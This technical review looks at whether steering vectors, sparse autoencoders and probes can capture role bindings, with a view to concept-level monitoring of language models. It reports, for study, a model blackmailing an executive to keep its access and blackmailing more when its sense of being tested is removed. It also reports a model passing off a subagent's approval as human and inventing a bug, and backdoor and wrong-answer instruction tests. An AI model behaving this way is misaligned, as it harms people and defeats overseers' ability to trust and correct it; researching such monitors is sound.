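Bas and Novak suggest that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge that isn't already active. Binding is probably not the main reason that steering toward Marie Curie worked poorly, even though "Marie Curie discovered radium" is a bound fact. The examples used to build the vector always put her in the same role, as the speaker, so the vector should point in the right direction. Steering toward pirates also worked poorly, though sounding like a pirate depends more on vocabulary than on who did what.

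Two other explanations are at least as plausible. The researchers steered at a single layer, which may suit personality traits better than biographical knowledge. Steering also damaged the text in general, and the personality traits may survive this damage better. Coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting. As the researchers increased the steering strength, the target behaviour typically became stronger and then weaker, while coherence fell throughout.

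Prompting has another advantage, which doesn't depend on binding. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) finds that a prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and weakly at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector is applied with the same strength at every token.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) tested vectors for 36 writing styles on two models. Bullet points, step-by-step structure and a formal or informal tone were among the easiest to steer, while rhyme, screenplay format and question-and-answer format were among the hardest. Binding could explain why these last three were hard, because a rhyme pairs two line endings and a screenplay assigns each line to a character. It doesn't explain why tweets were also among the hardest styles, or why rhetorical questions and words in capitals were among the easiest. Subbiah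 and colleagues' explanation is that steering works best for familiar styles that affect the whole text.

Many vectors also worked less well on summaries and emails than on the original short, general questions. These tasks did not require the model to keep two entities apart, so the more likely cause is that the vectors had captured something specific to the original questions.

Combining vectors caused further losses. With two styles at once, the average score fell by 16 to 40 points out of 100, depending on the model and the method. With four, most methods produced no sign of the requested styles. The styles all applied to the same text, so the model didn't have to record which style belonged to what. Vector strength is a simpler explanation for the losses, because averaging the vectors weakens each one, while adding them at full strength disturbs the activations more.

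### Targets that need no binding

Many useful steering targets are properties that only one thing could have. For example, when a researcher wants a formal reply, there is only one reply to make formal. Refusal is similar, and Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls it. In the tensor product calculation, such a property has only one role, so averaging over roles can't blur it.

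Function vectors for simple tasks also benefit when the prompt contains only one word to change, because they need to specify only the operation, not its target. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used such prompts to test 12 tasks on six models with several billion parameters each. Steering produced the correct past tense in 82 to 98 per cent of cases and the correct plural in 85 to 100 per cent. For the most successful tasks, rewording the prompt usually lowered accuracy by less than 10 points.

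Nadaf also found that, in 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering succeeded even though the logit lens, a simple method that applies the model's own output step to earlier layers, could rarely decode the answer at any layer. Failing to decode an answer is therefore a poor reason to expect steering to fail.

Whole-output steering can affect safety-relevant behaviour too. Sofroniew and colleagues tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company, where it could blackmail an executive called Kyle to stop him from restricting its access. Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and adding the "calm" vector made it much rarer. Kyle himself is desperate in this scenario. He begs a colleague to keep his affair secret, and the "desperate" vector is strongly active on his message. If the steering also acted on the tokens of his emails, it may have made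 Kyle seem easier to blackmail, as well as making the assistant more desperate.

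## Do sparse autoencoders recover bindings?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need labelled concepts, so they might turn up bindings that nobody thought to look for. An SAE's encoder turns an activation h into a long list of numbers z, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from them:

z = ReLU(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is a direction in the SAE's dictionary, and the corresponding entry of z, called a *latent*, gives the amount of that direction.

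In this design, a latent is active when a weighted sum of h's entries passes a threshold, and a linear probe uses the same kind of rule. A single latent therefore can't detect anything a linear probe can't, such as whether the agent and the patient are on the same team. It is less obvious which of the facts a linear probe can detect will get a latent.

### Echoes and pointers

Wattenberg and Viégas predicted two problems. Suppose a network stores an ordered pair as x + Ay, where A is a random rotation and x and y each contain a few of m concepts. Each activation is then a sum of a few directions from a set of 2m nearly perpendicular ones, and a good SAE will find all 2m. If the concepts are doctor, nurse and teacher, it learns six latents, three for agents and three for patients. Nothing in the dictionary links v_doctor, the doctor as agent, to Av_doctor, the doctor as patient, although they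 represent the same concept. Wattenberg and Viégas call these copies *echo features*. A list of three items would produce three copies of each concept.

For a monitor that needs to know who did what, echoes are partly good news, because each one is specific to a role. The danger is in mistaking one echo for the whole concept. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine a layer that adds information about the previous token to each token:

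t′ᵢ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁

A researcher who looks for toxicity at the last token of a prompt, which may be a harmless function word, may find only Av_toxic, the direction for "the previous word was toxic". Subtracting it leaves v_toxic in place, and v_toxic may have more influence on the next word. This may be one reason a vector that predicts a behaviour well can be poor at changing it. The current-entity and prior-entity slots that Bogdan and Lindsey found in Qwen3-32B look like echoes, though they match only loosely.

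If a network binds two vectors with an outer product, and each can contain any of m concepts, the binding can create m² features, one for each possible pair. If each concept occurs independently in one text in 1,000, a given pair occurs in one in a million, which may be too rare for an SAE to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas call information that a dictionary misses *dark matter*. They also cite an early SAE that had separate latents for prepositions in scientific writing and in discussions of poetry, but no general latent for English prepositions. Binding fillers to roles is less of a problem because there are few roles, so an SAE needs only 2,000 latents to cover a thousand people in two roles.

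Pointers and binding tags are hard to find for a different reason. If a network chose its tags at random for each text, one tag's latent might be active on "Alice" and "Paris" in one text and on "hammer" and "Box Q" in the next. A researcher would see nothing in common between these words and might dismiss the latent as noise. The tags in real language models are less arbitrary because they largely follow the order of mention, so a latent might be recognisable as "second item", but it still wouldn't identify what that item is.

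### An address with no latent of its own

Wattenberg and Viégas described their arguments as conjectural. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) tested the issue on a network with two attention layers, small enough to analyze in detail. *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by a member of the team, gives the details. Each prompt lists five to eight facts, such as "Bob home London", with a comma after each. It then gives a relation and an entity, and the network must supply the missing value. The network answered every test prompt correctly.

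In the first layer, one attention head writes an address at the comma after each fact, and another writes the value there. The address is almost exactly a sum:

address ≈ μ + u(entity) + v(relation)

Here μ is the average address. This formula explains 99.8 per cent of the variation among the addresses of 1,000 entity-relation pairs, and a linear probe decodes the pair with 100 per cent accuracy. The second layer finds the comma whose address matches the question and copies its value. When the researchers copied the correct fact's address to another fact's comma, the network's output was split between the two values. When they also corrupted the original address, the output switched to the other fact's value.

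They then trained SAEs with 1,024 latents, about eight active at a time. The network kept its full accuracy when it ran on the SAEs' reconstructions. For each item, they found the latent that detected it best and scored that latent by F1, which is 1 if the latent is active exactly when the item is present and falls with both misses and false alarms.

| Item | Activation | Average F1 of the best latent |
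|---|---|---|
| Entity | Output of the address head | 0.585 |
| Relation | Output of the address head | 0.778 |
| Entity and relation together | Residual stream | 0.195 |
| Value | Residual stream | 0.958 |

The pair score of 0.195 is the lowest, but also the least surprising. Because the address is a sum, the most economical dictionary has a latent for each entity and each relation, and none for the pairs. The 1,000 pairs probably come from 100 entities and 10 relations. If so, a perfect latent for "Bob" would be active for all ten of Bob's relations, and would score only 0.18 as a detector of any one of them. The entity and relation scores are stronger evidence against the SAE, because entities and relations do have their own directions and the SAE recovered them only partially.

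Allowing eight active latents may have contributed. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that if the data include every combination of features, any efficient dictionary other than the true one sometimes needs at least twice as many active features as the true one. An address has two varying parts, so eight latents leave plenty of room for a wrong dictionary.

The SAE has not lost the binding, however. A linear probe with weights w on the reconstruction Dz computes w · (Dz) = (Dᵀw) · z, which is a weighted sum of the latents z. So a linear probe on all the latents can read anything that a linear probe on the reconstruction can. But the main attraction of an SAE is that its latents can be inspected one at a time, and the binding is hard to find that way.

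Even a latent that captures a relation may do so only through how strongly it activates. *Order by Scale* describes a small transformer that records the order of two items by their relative weights. The pair 3, 8 might be 0.7 f(3) + 0.3 f(8), and the pair 8, 3 would then be 0.3 f(3) + 0.7 f(8). If each digit has its own latent, the same two latents are active for both pairs, so a researcher who recorded only which latents were active would miss the order. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* reports an SAE latent in such a model whose activation correlated at 0.807 with how much more attention went to the first item than to the second. Rescaling this latent swapped 49.8 per cent of the outputs.

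### More concepts than dimensions

A language model probably has far more concepts than dimensions. In that case a concept can be part of a linear sum and still be out of reach of a linear probe. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, illustrate this with three concepts in two dimensions, at most two of them active at once. To see how it works, let the direction for deception be (1, 0), for email (0, 1) and for code (−1, −1). If a text contains amounts p, q and r of these, each between 0 and 1, its activation is:

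h = (p − r, q − r)

The task is to detect whether p, the amount of deception, is above 0.5. Suppose the training texts combine deception with email, and email with code, but never deception with code. A probe that reads the first entry classifies these texts perfectly, because that entry equals p in texts without code and is never positive in texts with code but no deception. But a new text with 0.9 of deception and 0.6 of code has a first entry of 0.3, which is below the threshold, so the probe misses the deception. If all amounts between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the probe misses three quarters of the texts with p above 0.5.

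The activation still determines the answer. Since at most two concepts are active, r is the largest of 0, −h₁ and −h₂, and p is h₁ + r. In the new text, h is (0.3, −0.6), so r = 0.6 and p = 0.9. Taking a maximum is nonlinear, so a linear probe can't do it.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, work out how many dimensions d are needed for m concepts when at most k are active:

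nonlinear recovery: d of the order of k log(m/k) is enough

linear recovery: d must be at least of the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k)

The k² comes from crosstalk between concepts. In the worst case, all k crosstalk terms have the same sign and add up, so each has to be smaller than about 1/k. Keeping the overlap between directions that small requires a number of dimensions roughly proportional to k². Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a constant and a ReLU doesn't remove this limit, so it applies to the standard SAE encoder.

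Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that recovering one million concepts, with 100 active, requires about 920 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery. A typical transformer's 4,096 dimensions fall between the two. These estimates are rough because the researchers set the unknown constants in the formulas to 1. In their simulations, the constant for nonlinear recovery was about 2.

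The linear figure also assumes the worst case, since the probes have to work on every possible combination. If the directions are random, the leaks partly cancel. In 4,096 dimensions, 100 active concepts of size 1 produce a typical error of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16, against a signal of 1. A probe with a threshold of 0.5 would then raise a false alarm on fewer than one input in 1,000. That may be acceptable for a single monitor, but a million probes would raise about 700 false alarms on every input. Real concepts are neither random in direction nor independent, so the error could be much larger for particular combinations.

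### The encoder or the dictionary?

The standard nonlinear method is *sparse coding*. It starts from a dictionary D and searches, separately for each activation, for a short list of directions that add up to it, by minimising:

½|h − Dz|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The second term penalises long lists. An SAE's encoder replaces this search with a single step whose weights are fixed after training. Barin-Pacela and colleagues investigated whether that shortcut is why SAEs fail on new combinations.

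The simulated activations encoded between 50 and 10,000 concepts, with ten active at a time. All concepts except the first were split into two halves. The first concept appeared only with concepts from one half in training, and only with concepts from the other half in testing. For each method, a classifier then predicted from the recovered concept values whether the first concept's value was above 0.5.

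With the true dictionary, sparse coding was about 97 per cent accurate on the new combinations at every size. A classical method learns the dictionary by alternating between finding the amounts and improving the directions. With up to 500 concepts, it scored 92 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for a linear probe, but with more concepts it fell behind the probe. SAE latents had no consistent advantage over the raw activations.

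The researchers then kept each SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the search. The average correlation between recovered and true amounts generally stayed between 0.15 and 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for the classically learned dictionary. The main exception was the Top-K SAE, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest latents and did well when there were few concepts. The other SAEs' dictionaries contained the wrong directions, which no search can fix, and more training data didn't help much. Classical dictionary learning also failed at 5,000 concepts, so no known method works at the scale of a language model.

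This conclusion reverses an earlier one. In the abstract for the conference proceedings, Barin-Pacela and colleagues attributed the problem to the encoder and reported that replacing it helped substantially, even when they kept the SAE's dictionary. In the revised paper, replacing the encoder still helps somewhat. With 5,000 concepts and the best λ, it raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, but the true dictionary gave about 0.95.

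They also tested real language models on eight text-classification tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story. The table gives the average accuracies from the corrected version.

| Model | Sparse coding, learned dictionary | SAE | Linear probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

On Gemma, sparse coding beat the SAE on all eight tasks and the linear probe on six. On Pythia, its lead over the probe was about as large as the uncertainty in the probe's score. The test texts came from the same distribution as the training texts, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language. So the results show that sparse coding is practical on real activations, but they don't test the failure seen in the simulations.

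### Why plain probes can still win

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes trained on SAE latents with probes trained directly on activations, mainly in Gemma-2-9B. In eight tasks, the test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example by being in another language or having cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The probes trained on activations usually did better on these tasks. One latent seemed to detect the phrase "living room". In English, it ranked a text with the phrase above one without it 99 per cent of the time. After translation into French, this fell to 64 per cent, and the latent was not active on the French phrase.

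This is consistent with the argument that linear probes are inadequate when concepts outnumber dimensions, because a plain probe can perform worse than the true dictionary would allow and still outperform an SAE with a poor dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' larger simulations show a similar ranking.

Labels give the plain probe an advantage too. It can use any direction that helps with the task, whereas a probe on SAE latents is limited to a dictionary learned without those labels. The "living room" latent was narrower than the concept, like the latents for prepositions in particular kinds of writing. Even if the SAE had a separate latent for the French phrase, training on English texts would not lead the probe to give it weight. Kantamneni and colleagues also changed the language and the names in the texts, which is a different test from withholding a combination of concepts.

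### New combinations and new roles

The concepts in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations are not bound to one another, so even recovering them perfectly would not show who deceives whom. The additive-address network's activations do bind entities to relations, but its SAEs had trouble isolating the parts even when no combinations were withheld.

The two problems become the same if the dictionary has a separate direction for each filler in each role. Suppose an SAE's training texts include a model deceiving a developer and a scammer deceiving a user, but never a model deceiving a user. The dictionary can still contain both "model as deceiver" and "user as deceived", so the SAE only has to detect them in a new combination, as in the simulations.

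If the training texts never show a model deceiving anyone, nothing in training pushes the SAE to learn a direction for "model as deceiver", and a better encoder can't add one. A fitted tensor product, like the one Zhang and McCoy used to build their SAE features, could predict the missing direction by combining a known filler with a known role. An ordinary SAE learns each direction separately and has no such step.

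## Can a probe read whole propositions?

One way to recognise a combination that never occurred in training is to read its parts separately and then work out which ones belong together. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) does this with a *propositional probe*. From the activations for "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist.", the probe should recover WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). It finds the people and occupations with linear probes, then multiplies pairs of activations to match each person to a job.

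### Finding the words

Most of the experiments used Tulu-2-13B, a 40-layer version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each text states the country, occupation and favourite food of each of two people, which makes six propositions. The words come from fixed lists of 60 names, 16 countries, 14 occupations and 41 foods.

Each list has its own probe, which runs on every token's activation at layer 20. The direction for "lawyer" is the mean activation for "lawyer" minus the average of the means for all 14 occupations. At each token, the occupation probe outputs the occupation whose direction has the largest dot product with the activation, or nothing if no dot product passes a threshold.

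### Finding the binding subspace

Feng and colleagues look for the part of the activation that holds the binding tags, so that they can match people with attributes. They start with texts such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore. Therefore, John lives in". They move the two people's tags to their midpoint, and do the same for the two countries' tags, so that the tags no longer show which country is John's. They then add a vector x to one person's activation and a vector y to the activation of that person's country. F(x, y) is the probability that the model names the right country, averaged over questions about the two people.

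If the model relies only on tags and chooses between the two countries, F starts at ½. Adding x alone shouldn't change it, because both countries still have the same tag. Adding y alone may make one country more likely, but equally so for both people, so the average stays at ½. The first effect to appear is therefore a product:

F(x, y) ≈ ½ + xᵀHy

H is a matrix of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂yⱼ at x = y = 0, which measures the effect of changing entry i of x and entry j of y together.

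A singular value decomposition splits H into pairs of directions, one for people and one for attributes, and ranks the pairs by their joint effect. Feng and colleagues keep the top 50 directions for people, out of 5,120. If two tokens have components aₖ and bₖ along direction k, and sₖ is the strength of that direction, their similarity is:

d(a, b) = s₁²a₁b₁ + s₂²a₂b₂ + … + s₅₀²a₅₀b₅₀

They compute this at layer 15 and use the people's directions for attributes too, because they think matching tokens share a tag at that layer but have different tags in later layers.

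### Greg and Laura

Suppose that only one direction matters, with strength 1, and that the four words have the components shown in brackets. The similarities are then:

| | Greg (1) | Laura (−1) |
|---|---|---|
| nurse (0.8) | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| physicist (−0.9) | −0.9 | 0.9 |

For each occupation, the method chooses the name with the highest similarity, which gives Greg for "nurse" and Laura for "physicist". The attribute's list determines the relation, so an occupation always produces WorksAs.

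The probes that Feng and colleagues tested would have missed both jobs, because neither is among their 14 occupations. For listed words, the method needs only 131 directions and one similarity measure to cover 60 × 71 = 4,260 possible propositions. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticises probes for fixed propositions, such as those for Othello boards, because they can't produce a proposition that nobody anticipated. It credits Feng and colleagues with using the structure of propositions to extend probes for single concepts.

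Because the method takes the relation from the list, "Greg used to be a lawyer" could produce the same proposition as "Greg is a lawyer", and a text that gives both a birthplace and a home would produce two LivesIn propositions. The method also can't identify who deceives whom, because both people would be bound to the same event and the similarity is symmetric, so it doesn't distinguish their roles. Feng and colleagues say a larger version would need role-filler binding.

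### Stories, translations and wrong answers

Feng and colleagues built the probes from texts that follow a simple template. For harder tests, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite such texts as short stories and translate them into Spanish. For comparison, they prompted Tulu for the names and then for each person's attributes, restricting its answers to the lists.

They also tried two settings designed to make the model answer wrongly. In one, they inserted an instruction before the text to give wrong answers. In the other, they fine-tuned the model to answer wrongly whenever the input had a certain trigger (a backdoor). In the table, overlap is the number of propositions in both the output and the truth, divided by the number in at least one of them.

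| Text | All six right: model's answers | All six right: probes | Overlap: model's answers | Overlap: probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 100% | 97% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Story | 93% | 55% | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish | 40% | 26% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template, inserted instruction | 7% | 98% | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Story, inserted instruction | 4% | 55% | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish, inserted instruction | 6% | 24% | 0.51 | 0.76 |
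| Spanish, backdoor | 0% | 9% | 0.00 | 0.68 |

On ordinary stories, the model's answers were much better than the probes' readings. Most of the probes' failures probably came from misread words, because if the four word probes made independent errors, all four would be right on only 68 per cent of the stories and 35 per cent of the translations. The binding step also contributes, since replacing the 50 directions with random ones reduced the overlap on template texts from 0.99 to 0.33.

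The inserted instruction had almost no effect on the probes, and the backdoor had some effect. A third test used texts that state the sex of two people with stereotypically male or female occupations. The probes were less biased than the model's answers, but they too were more accurate when the facts fitted the stereotype. Bias therefore seems to affect the model's binding as well as its answers.

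These results show that a model can give a wrong answer while its activations still hold the right facts. But the text also states every one of those facts, so the results don't show that a monitor needs activations to find them. A second model reading the same text would be a harder baseline to beat than the model under attack. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) compared methods that describe activations in words with a baseline that saw only the text. The baseline did as well or better on tasks that ask for features of the input.

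### Where the matching fails

To check that the 50 directions hold the tags, Feng and colleagues took texts about three people and swapped two people's components along those directions. The model then swapped those two people's attributes in its answers. Swapping along random directions didn't have this effect. A subspace trained by gradient descent to swap the first two people didn't work for the second and third.

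The similarity score is less reliable than the swaps. With three people, it didn't clearly separate the second person from the third. The researchers suspect that some of the 50 directions are unrelated to binding and add noise.

Extra words between a name and its country did not make the probes less accurate, but an unusual order did. One set of texts introduced two friends by name, then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". The probes got both countries right in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for random matching and 0 per cent for matching by order alone. In most failures, they assigned both countries to the same person. Requiring a different person for each country raised the score to 76 per cent. This suggests that the subspace encodes order as well as meaning, which fits the order signal that Dai and colleagues found in Llama2-7B.

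### Reading the relation too

Later methods also identify which relation holds. The grid that Dai and colleagues found in 2026 has a separate index for relations, so a decoder can distinguish where Bob was born from where he lives.

Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026), in *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, read relations between two entities of the same kind. They train a matrix B that maps the difference between two activations into a smaller space:

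δᵢⱼ = B(hᵢ − hⱼ)

The length of δᵢⱼ should show how closely the two entities are related, and its direction should show which relation holds between them. Each relation, such as "helps", has its own direction. Swapping the entities reverses δᵢⱼ, so "the pilot helps the farmer" and "the farmer helps the pilot" give vectors in opposite directions. The probe can therefore represent who does what to whom, which Feng and colleagues' similarity can't.

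The researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on descriptions of five kinds of structure, including family trees, spatial layouts and people who follow or help one another. In the middle layers, the rank correlation between predicted and true values was about 0.8 for distance and between 0.5 and 0.7 for the type of relation. Steering along the relation directions also changed the model's probability of answering correctly. Accuracy fell considerably with names that were not in the training texts. In descriptions of people who help or follow one another, adding two people more than halved the score for the type of relation.

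The geometry also cannot represent some combinations of facts. If the pilot and the farmer help each other, δ would have to equal both the "helps" direction and its opposite. If the pilot helps two people, both would have to be at the same point. Diego-Simón and colleagues acknowledge that the probe suits only structures that fit in flat space, and cannot represent many-to-many relations exactly.

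### The Hyperdimensional Probe

Bronzini and colleagues translate activations into an artificial code whose rules are known, the entrywise-product scheme with vectors of +1s and −1s. Their main task is completing analogies such as "Denmark : krone = Mexico :", where the answer is "peso". The method has three stages:

1. It takes the last token's activations from the second half of the layers, groups similar layers into five clusters, and adds up the cluster averages to get one vector.
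2. A neural network with 55 to 71 million weights converts this vector into 4,096 signs. Its training target is the sign of each entry of denmark ∘ krone + mexico ∘ peso.
3. Multiplying the result by the vector for Mexico unbinds its partner, and the probe looks for similar vectors on its list of concepts.

A perfect code would give "peso" a cosine similarity of about 0.5 after unbinding, because taking signs discards half the information from each pair. An unrelated concept would typically score within 0.02 of zero, so the researchers' threshold of 0.1 easily separates the two.

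The probe was trained on about 396,000 analogies on subjects from currencies to grammar, then tested on the same word pairs in a new template, "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to". Across six models with 355 million to 109 billion parameters, the probe's top concept was the right answer in 83 per cent of cases. The models gave the right next word in 35 per cent, and decoding their layers with the models' own output step found it in 54 per cent. The comparison with the models' next-word accuracy is partly misleading, because Llama 4 Scout usually produced a space before any word.

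Bronzini and colleagues suggest that the models represent answers that they fail to give. But the network was trained on every word pair, so if the activation contained only "Mexico" and something about currencies, the network could have supplied "peso" from memory. The mathematical analogies are some evidence against pure memorisation. Those pairs were in the training data too, yet for two of the larger models the probe found no concept in about 89 per cent of them.

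The researchers also chose which concept to unbind by comparing the results with the words in the prompt and the correct answer, which a monitor wouldn't know. The choice was usually the obvious one, here "Mexico", so this probably inflates the score only slightly.

The fixed concept list covers only concepts the researchers chose and trained on. The encoding used for the analogies also doesn't mark roles. Since multiplication gives the same result in either order, model ∘ user would be the same whether the model deceives the user or the user deceives the model. Adding role vectors, as in agent ∘ model + patient ∘ user, would distinguish the two cases, but the network would then need training examples with labelled roles.

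A second experiment tested natural text, using 10,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Its target code was a plain sum, such as name + ship for "What was the name of the ship", so there were no bindings to recover.

### What a flexible probe can do by itself

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the random-label check that Belinkov reviews, called a *control task*. Each word is assigned a random label that it keeps in every sentence, so "dog" might always be labeled a verb. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

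"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" tested whether probes on ELMo, an early language model, could label parts of speech and find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control for the second task trained the probe to link each word to itself, to the first word or to the last word of the sentence. The choice was random for each distinct word but stayed the same wherever that word appeared.

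| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Grammatical link | Product of two activations | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Grammatical link | One hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

The probe in the third row is the most relevant to binding because it multiplies activations, as a tag comparison does. It could memorise almost as well as parse. Dropout, which randomly ignores some inputs during training, raised its selectivity to 16.7 but had little effect on the probes with hidden layers. Reducing the hidden layer to ten units worked better for parts of speech, raising selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

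Feng and colleagues' similarity is also a product, but it leaves less room for memorisation because they derive it from the model's sensitivity and don't fit it to labelled pairs of tokens. Memorisation is a greater risk for the Hyperdimensional Probe. Bronzini and colleagues tested it with permuted activations and by unbinding with unrelated concepts, and accuracy fell to between 8 and 10 per cent. These tests show that the output depends on the activation, but a network that had memorised the pairs would fail them too. A control task would pair the words at random, so that Mexico might always go with "swimming", and train a new network on the same activations. If that network did as well on the new template, the 83 per cent would be weak evidence of what the models represent.

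Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as the check on a probe's accuracy, but it has critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks remove ambiguity. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one label in the control, so a probe that memorises words is ideal for it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task drops sharply when the language model has random weights, so that accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring the length of the shortest description of the labels given the activations, which penalises a probe that needs a lot of information to reach its accuracy.

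Flexible probes can also be justified. Huang and colleagues note that a probe's expected loss on new data is the uncertainty about the binding that remains given the activation, plus the probe's own error. That error is never negative, so a probe with a lower expected loss gives a closer estimate of the remaining uncertainty. This is the right way to measure what an activation contains. But an activation that preserves the whole text contains every binding in that text, even if the model never worked out any of them.

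### Random networks and causal tests

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a probe that succeeds on one must be relying on the words or on its own training. Diego-Simón and colleagues' probe scored close to zero on randomly initialised models of every size they tried, which is good evidence that pretraining produces the structure the probe reads.

Causal tests are a stronger check, but only if the map between activations and concepts is simple. In the usual test, a researcher maps an activation to a set of variables, replaces one variable with its value from another run, and maps the result back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) proves that if the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any network passes this test for any algorithm. Such a map can compute the right answer itself and output an activation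 that makes the network produce it.

They confirmed this with sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model must name the receiver. When the map was flexible, even language models with random weights passed in 100 per cent of cases. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough. This suggests that studies should report how complex a map has to be, as well as whether one exists.

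Feng and colleagues' swaps are more convincing by this standard, since they use a fixed linear subspace and swaps in random subspaces fail. The main Hyperdimensional Probe can't be tested this way, because it converts activations into codes but not back. Bronzini and colleagues have tried a two-way version to change the language a model writes in, but that task doesn't involve binding.

### Comparing the methods

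| Method | Relations or roles needed in advance | Vocabulary | Token positions | Main cost | Most natural test of binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propositional probes, Feng and colleagues | One relation per list of attributes | 131 listed words | None, the probes scan every token | About five hours on at most four GPUs for the second derivatives | Stories about two people, and Spanish translations |
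| Grid decoder, Dai and colleagues | Order in which the text introduces entities and relations | None for the indices | The attribute's token | A regression on labelled texts | Generated stories, and real documents similar to them |
| Polar probe, Diego-Simón and colleagues | Types of relation | No fixed list, but new names reduce accuracy | A list of the entities added after the text | 600 labelled descriptions per domain | More natural versions of the spatial descriptions |
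| Hyperdimensional Probe, Bronzini and colleagues | The form of the code | 2,996 concepts | The last token | A network with 55–71 million weights and 396,000 training texts | Analogies in a fixed template |

All of these methods take little compute to run once they are built. Propositional probes take about 670,000 multiplications per token to check for all 131 words, while a model with 13 billion parameters takes roughly 13 billion to process the token. Preparing the methods takes more effort, especially listing the words and relations that might matter.

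Propositional probes scan every token, which makes them the easiest of the four to apply to an unfamiliar text, but they depend on each word being decodable at its own position. Feng and colleagues made this easier by choosing names, countries and occupations that are each a single token. A monitor would also have to track people when the text refers to them by pronouns or descriptions. In a small qualitative test, "the former" and "the latter" did have the same tags as the people they referred to.

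## What can a concept-level monitor detect, and how should it be tested?

Propositional probes work from a list of words that researchers prepare in advance. A monitor for unexpected plans would be more useful if it could find the words itself. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, developed at Anthropic, which finds words that a model is disposed to say, including ones that never appear in its output.

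### The workspace lens

The method, called the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to an activation h changes the final layer's activation, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging this effect over tokens and a thousand prompts gives one matrix J per layer:

J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

word scores = W_U norm(J h)

Here norm rescales the vector, and W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token in its vocabulary. The top-scoring tokens roughly describe the activation. Averaging over many texts should pick out what an activation generally makes the model more likely to output, rather than what the model is about to output in one particular text.

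Each vocabulary word has its own direction, a row of W_U J, and about 25 of these are noticeably active at a time. The *verbalizable workspace* is the part of an activation that a few of these directions can reproduce. It is named after a theory of human consciousness in which a small workspace broadcasts information to the rest of the brain. The workspace accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in activations, but it largely determines what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item, such as a sport, and then swapped the vector for its choice with the vector for another item. Swapping only the workspace part put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped only the rest.

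They also used the lens to look for unspoken reasoning in safety tests. In the scenario where Claude can blackmail an executive, the lens showed the words "leverage" and "scandal" while the model was reading about his affair, before it had written anything. It also showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for words like these last two, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and the number of blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The model's suspicion that it was being tested was therefore one reason it had not attempted blackmail.

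The lens doesn't show who is doing what. In one audit, "fake" and "fraud" appeared when Claude Opus 4.5 read search results that somebody else had fabricated. In other audits, both words appeared when Claude Opus 4.6 passed off its own subagent's approval as a human's, and "fake" appeared when it was inventing a software bug. An alarm that only matches words can't distinguish these cases, though a reviewer with the transcript can.

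Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts are bound, and they leave open whether the workspace has further structure that the lens misses. They also don't think monitoring the workspace is sufficient by itself, since well-practised behaviour may bypass it and some concepts have no single-token name.

If activations are tensor products, there is a reason to expect that the lens can't distinguish roles. A model may say "doctor" whether the doctor is the agent or the patient, so averaging over texts would give roughly f_doctor ⊗ (r_agent + r_patient). A steering vector contains the same mixture of roles when its examples show the teacher in both.

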